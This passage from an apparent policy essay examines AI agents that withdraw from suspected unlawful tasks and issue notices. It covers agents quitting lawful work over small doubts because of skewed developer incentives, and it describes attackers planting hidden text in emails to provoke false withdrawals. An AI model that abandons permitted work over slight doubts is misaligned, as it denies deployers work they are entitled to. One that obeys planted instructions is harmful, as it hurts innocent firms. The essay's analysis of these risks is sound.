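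Naming the model and its version in the notice would partly address this problem, because overseers could then count many notices from one version as a single opinion until someone has checked the evidence. If the same reason for withdrawing appears a thousand times in an hour, the developer should suspect its own update. Overseers who want an independent second opinion would have to ask a person or a model with a different training history.

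### Withdrawals provoked by planted text

Agents read documents from strangers, some of which contain instructions aimed at the agent. A competitor of the haulage firm could send the wholesaler an email with hidden text claiming that the firm's invoices were forged. If the agent believed the claim, that one email would stop the wholesaler's payments to the firm.

Even a modest number of attacks would make an agent's withdrawals much less credible. If attackers provoked 500 extra withdrawals from the more accurate agent in the example, the share of its withdrawals that were right would fall from 82% to 43%. Attackers could also plant text that reassured the agent about false invoices. Slavkovik and colleagues say that any system of machine reporting would need protection against false reports and deliberate gaming. They add that attackers can exploit the reporting channel itself to extract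 confidential information.

The best defence is probably to make the agent cite evidence that its overseers can check without the agent. In the sample notice, anyone can compare the eleven invoices with the warehouse log. If the only support for a withdrawal is one email from an unknown sender, the compliance staff can treat the email as an attack until they learn more. They could also rerun the task without it and see whether the agent still withdraws.

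*Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that an independent auditor could certify that someone had manipulated an agent in this way, so that those affected could have its actions reversed. For a withdrawal, that would mean cancelling the notice and paying the invoices, though the haulage firm would still have waited for its money.

### Confidentiality and innocent firms

A deployer shares its accounts with an agent on the understanding that they stay private. For Slavkovik and colleagues, only a report about the company that makes or runs the machine can count as whistleblowing. They treat a disclosure about the machine's user as an exception to confidentiality that needs its own justification. A wholesaler that runs an agent to do its own bookkeeping could claim to be both the company running the machine and its user, and their paper does not settle that case.

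Most of the sample notice would stay inside the company, which removes much of the difficulty. The outside copies can leave out the invoices, and the haulage firm's copy can also leave out the ground for withdrawing. Complete secrecy isn't possible, though. Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that registering only a fingerprint of a record still reveals that something happened at a certain time. An auditor's resignation likewise shows that something happened and when, even if the auditor gives no details.

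The possible harm to innocent firms is a stronger reason not to publish every notice. If agents wrongly withdrew from 1% of tasks, a company that never broke the law would receive 1,000 notices in 100,000 tasks. If each one became public, the company's bank and suppliers might stop dealing with it. Super Micro's shares plunged when its auditor resigned, but that auditor had spent months on the audit, while an agent may have spent only 40 minutes on the invoices before withdrawing.

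Regulators could learn from the notices without exposing anyone. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites aviation, where confidential reports help the whole industry learn from mistakes, but adds that accountability will probably require some government intervention too. A regulator could also compare withdrawal rates across firms. If the same agent withdraws from 1% of tasks at most firms but 1.4% at one, the difference of about 400 notices in 100,000 tasks is far too large to be chance, even though most of the notices are false alarms. The firm might just handle an unusual kind of work, so the regulator should ask about that before accusing it of wrongdoing.

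The deployer's right to reply also protects a company that has done nothing wrong. An innocent wholesaler can find the missing delivery notes and close the case in an hour, before anyone outside has heard about it. Super Micro had weaker protection because it could not answer before the market reacted.

### Agents that quit too readily

If developers pay only when their agents help with something illegal, they will make agents that stop over small doubts. Suppose a developer expects to lose $100,000 if its agent completes an unlawful task, but only $1,000 in goodwill if the agent abandons a lawful one. Let *p* be the chance that the task is unlawful. Finishing it costs the developer *p* × $100,000 on average, and withdrawing costs (1 − *p*) × $1,000, so the developer does better if the agent withdraws whenever *p* is above about 1%.

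Auditors seem to have done something similar after Enron. The problem could be worse for agents, because one developer's decision would change the behaviour of every copy. Users would soon learn to ignore the notices.

Making false withdrawals more expensive would raise the threshold. If each one cost the developer $25,000, perhaps because the developer had promised to compensate deployers, the agent should withdraw only when *p* is above 20%. Publishing false-withdrawal rates would also raise the threshold, since deployers would avoid agents that kept stopping for no reason.

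Customers may push for too few withdrawals, because a deployer that wanted an agent to break the law would see a low withdrawal rate as a selling point. An overseer should therefore ask both how often the agent abandons lawful work and how often it finishes unlawful work.

An agent may also quit because it has misunderstood the law, and no payment will fix that. *Law-Following AI* warns that an agent reasoning for itself could reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions". A fixed list of grounds for withdrawal would help a little. If an agent reports eleven missing deliveries, a warehouse manager can check that factual claim whatever the agent thinks the law requires.
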